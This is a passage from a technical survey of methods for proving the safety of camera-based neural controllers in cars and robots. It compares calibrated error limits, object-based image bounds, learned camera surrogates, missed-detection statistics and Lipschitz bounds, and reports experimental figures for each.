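The tests used 64×64 images of a moving white circle and 800×600 dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. One estimator for the dashboard images was a small convolutional network, trained on about 30,000 images without a Lipschitz limit. In 200 runs per setting, the controllers designed with the new condition stayed near the training data, while conventional controllers left it, and then both perception and control failed.

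A follow-up by Dean and Recht, *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), uses a single error limit that holds everywhere within a set radius. The controller then has to keep the vehicle inside that radius.

### A measured limit in place of a proven one

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to nonlinear plants and larger images. DINOv2, a pretrained network, extracts features from each image, and a small trained network reduces them to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the state. Leeman and colleagues then fit a smooth curve above the errors they observe, so the error limit can be larger where the camera's view is poor.

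An optimizer jointly plans a path and the feedback along it. It computes a tube around the path that contains every state the plant could reach if the error limit holds, and keeps this tube away from obstacles. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, an almost opaque patch hid part of the scene. The optimizer's path went around the patch, while the path from a planner that assumed perfect perception went through it.

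In the car park, the proof depends on the fitted error limit. With 50 calibration images, the limit held at 91.4% of 500 random test states, and with 500 images it held at 99%. Using 1,500 images didn't improve this. If the error had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit at each of the plan's 30 steps, about a quarter of runs would contain at least one such step.

In practice, an error above the limit rarely led to a failure. The car violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs, compared with 6.5% with the planner that assumed perfect perception and 56% with one that planned without safety margins. A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, stayed inside its tube and avoided the furniture in all three runs with onboard images.

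The method doesn't use a Lipschitz bound. Leeman and colleagues agree that such bounds would be rigorous, but consider them typically too conservative or not smooth enough for the optimizer. A sufficiently tight bound on the whole perception error could make the proof rigorous. But DINOv2 uses attention layers, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound would have to be local.

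### Moving the objects in the image

Some scenes are simple enough to describe exactly. Estornell and colleagues split an image into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and specify how each one moves and turns with the state. Their method then works as follows:

1. Start with a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees.
2. For each object, compute upper and lower limits for every pixel as linear functions of the object's position and angle.
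3. Combine the objects into limits for the whole image, taking into account which object covers which.
4. Pass these limits through the network to get a range of commands, and through the plant to get a range of next states. Repeat from there.

The linear functions capture how pixels change together. Suppose a network measures the tilt of the 100-pixel edge by adding the 50 upper edge pixels, subtracting the 50 lower ones and multiplying by 0.1 degrees. If the edge moves sideways by up to one pixel, all 100 values rise by the same amount and the output doesn't change.

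| What the proof uses | Proven change in the output |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound of 1 degree per unit and an image distance of 10 | Up to 10 degrees |
| Separate limits of 0 and 1 for each pixel | Up to 5 degrees |
| Every pixel as a function of the same shift | None |

The method therefore doesn't need a Lipschitz bound, and computing a tighter one for the same network wouldn't change its result.

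Estornell and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot) with colour images of up to 100×100 pixels. The controllers were fully connected networks with six layers, so the tests don't cover convolutions. At the largest size, computing the image limits took 4 seconds for the single pendulum and 26 seconds for the double pendulum. The sets of reachable states were useful for several time steps but became looser over time, and they tended to be looser for larger images.

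Unlike the sampled error limits, these sets are proven to contain every reachable state, but only if the objects look and move exactly as specified. Estornell and colleagues consider this approach well suited to simulators, where the state is available, and say that real scenes would need a further guarantee. A street with trees, shadows and reflections would also be hard to split into objects by hand.

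### Learned models of the camera

For more complex scenes, researchers train a second network to imitate the camera by computing an image from the vehicle's state. A verifier can then analyse this surrogate, the controller and the plant as one chain. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a surrogate that produces exactly one image for each state, and tests it on four vision-based control tasks. A real camera records different images from the same place at noon and at dusk, and a surrogate with one image per state cannot represent that variation.

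The surrogate in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) takes the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees, as an additional input. A proof then covers every altitude in this range, even if the altitude changes from one image to the next. Earlier surrogates were mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use random numbers as their additional inputs. These numbers have no direct physical meaning, so it isn't clear which conditions a proof covers.

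In the main test, a simulated car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. A convolutional network estimates the distance from 32×32 images, and another network uses this estimate and the true speed to choose the braking force 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, and are divided into 10,000 cells. A cell is verified if the car provably stops in time from every state in it, and falsified if a simulated run from it ends in a collision.

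| Surrogate | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, with sun altitude | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In the colour test, Akinwande and colleagues hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells.

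No controller could stop the car in time in most of the falsified cells, so these cells don't reveal a fault in the network. At full braking, the car slows by 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from the highest speed. In about 32% of the starting region, the car is too fast and too close to stop.

The verifier computes linear bounds for each small set of states and doesn't use a Lipschitz bound. Networks with smaller Lipschitz constants might be faster to verify, but Akinwande and colleagues didn't test this. Within 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with a small convolutional estimator and only 10 with a large attention-based one. The convolutional estimator was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention-based one.

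They don't claim that the proofs cover rounding errors in the software that computes the limits. More seriously, no proof connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the colour surrogate on CARLA images, so it may miss things a real camera would record.

### Missed detections

A perception system can also miss the car ahead entirely. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, describe such failures statistically, without modelling the camera or the network. In their model, detection switches on and off at random with known average rates, and the measurements contain random noise. Solving a linear matrix inequality then gives a controller that eventually keeps the average squared tracking error below a finite limit.

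In the simulations, a car follows another at a distance of 5 metres. At the rates used, the system misses the car ahead about 11% of the time in the easier setting and about 43% in the hardest, and each gap lasts a quarter of a second on average. Each of four controllers ran 500 times. All four worked in the easiest scenario, where the lead car kept a constant speed. In the hardest, where the lead car also changed speed, only the new controller remained stable, and the others' failures included collisions.

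The guarantee doesn't rule out a collision. If the average squared error is at most 1 square metre, the chance of being 5 metres or more off at a given moment is at most 1 in 25. The rates also have to be known in advance, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that weather, traffic and light can change them.

This method doesn't use a Lipschitz bound, so a tighter one wouldn't change the theorem. A bound on the detector could show that small pixel noise never causes a missed detection, but it wouldn't help when fog hides the car.

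### Joining the two kinds of proof

| Proof | Changes it covers | What must be true of the real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel certificate | Every change up to ε | Nothing beyond the limit ε |
| Dean and colleagues | New positions near the training data | The error grows no faster than S |
| Leeman and colleagues | New positions in the calibrated region | The error stays below the fitted limit |
| Estornell and colleagues | Specified movements of known objects | Objects look and move as specified |
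| Akinwande and colleagues | New positions and sun altitudes | Its images match those of the surrogate |
| Yan and colleagues | Random missed detections and noise | Failures follow the assumed statistics |

The pixel certificate needs the fewest assumptions about the camera but covers only tiny changes. The proof for emergency braking covers large changes in light, but only for images that the surrogate can produce. A real image with a little sensor noise almost never matches one of these exactly.

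A Lipschitz bound could close this gap. If every real image is within a distance δ of the surrogate's image for the same conditions, the estimated distances to the obstacle from the two images differ by at most L · δ. The verifier could add this amount to the estimate's possible error, and the proof would then hold for the real camera too.

The colour surrogate isn't accurate enough for this. Its root-mean-square error on new simulated images is 0.118, or about 30 grey levels per value, which corresponds to a δ of about 6.5 for a typical image. Two 32×32 colour images can be at most 55 units apart, so an estimator that correctly reports distances from 5 to 60 metres needs an L of at least 1 metre per unit. The allowance would therefore be at least 6.5 metres. Reducing it to half a metre would require a surrogate error of at most about 2 grey levels. The error would have to be even smaller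 in practice, because images of the same road are much less than 55 units apart and the estimator needs a larger L to tell them apart.

Akinwande and colleagues came closer with a simpler scene, training a surrogate for an aircraft's view of a runway with greyscale images of only 8×16 pixels. Its typical δ is about 0.36, which by the same reasoning means an allowance of at least 0.6 metres for the aircraft's sideways position on a runway 20 metres wide. But these are average errors on simulated images, and the proof would need a limit that holds for every image from the real camera.
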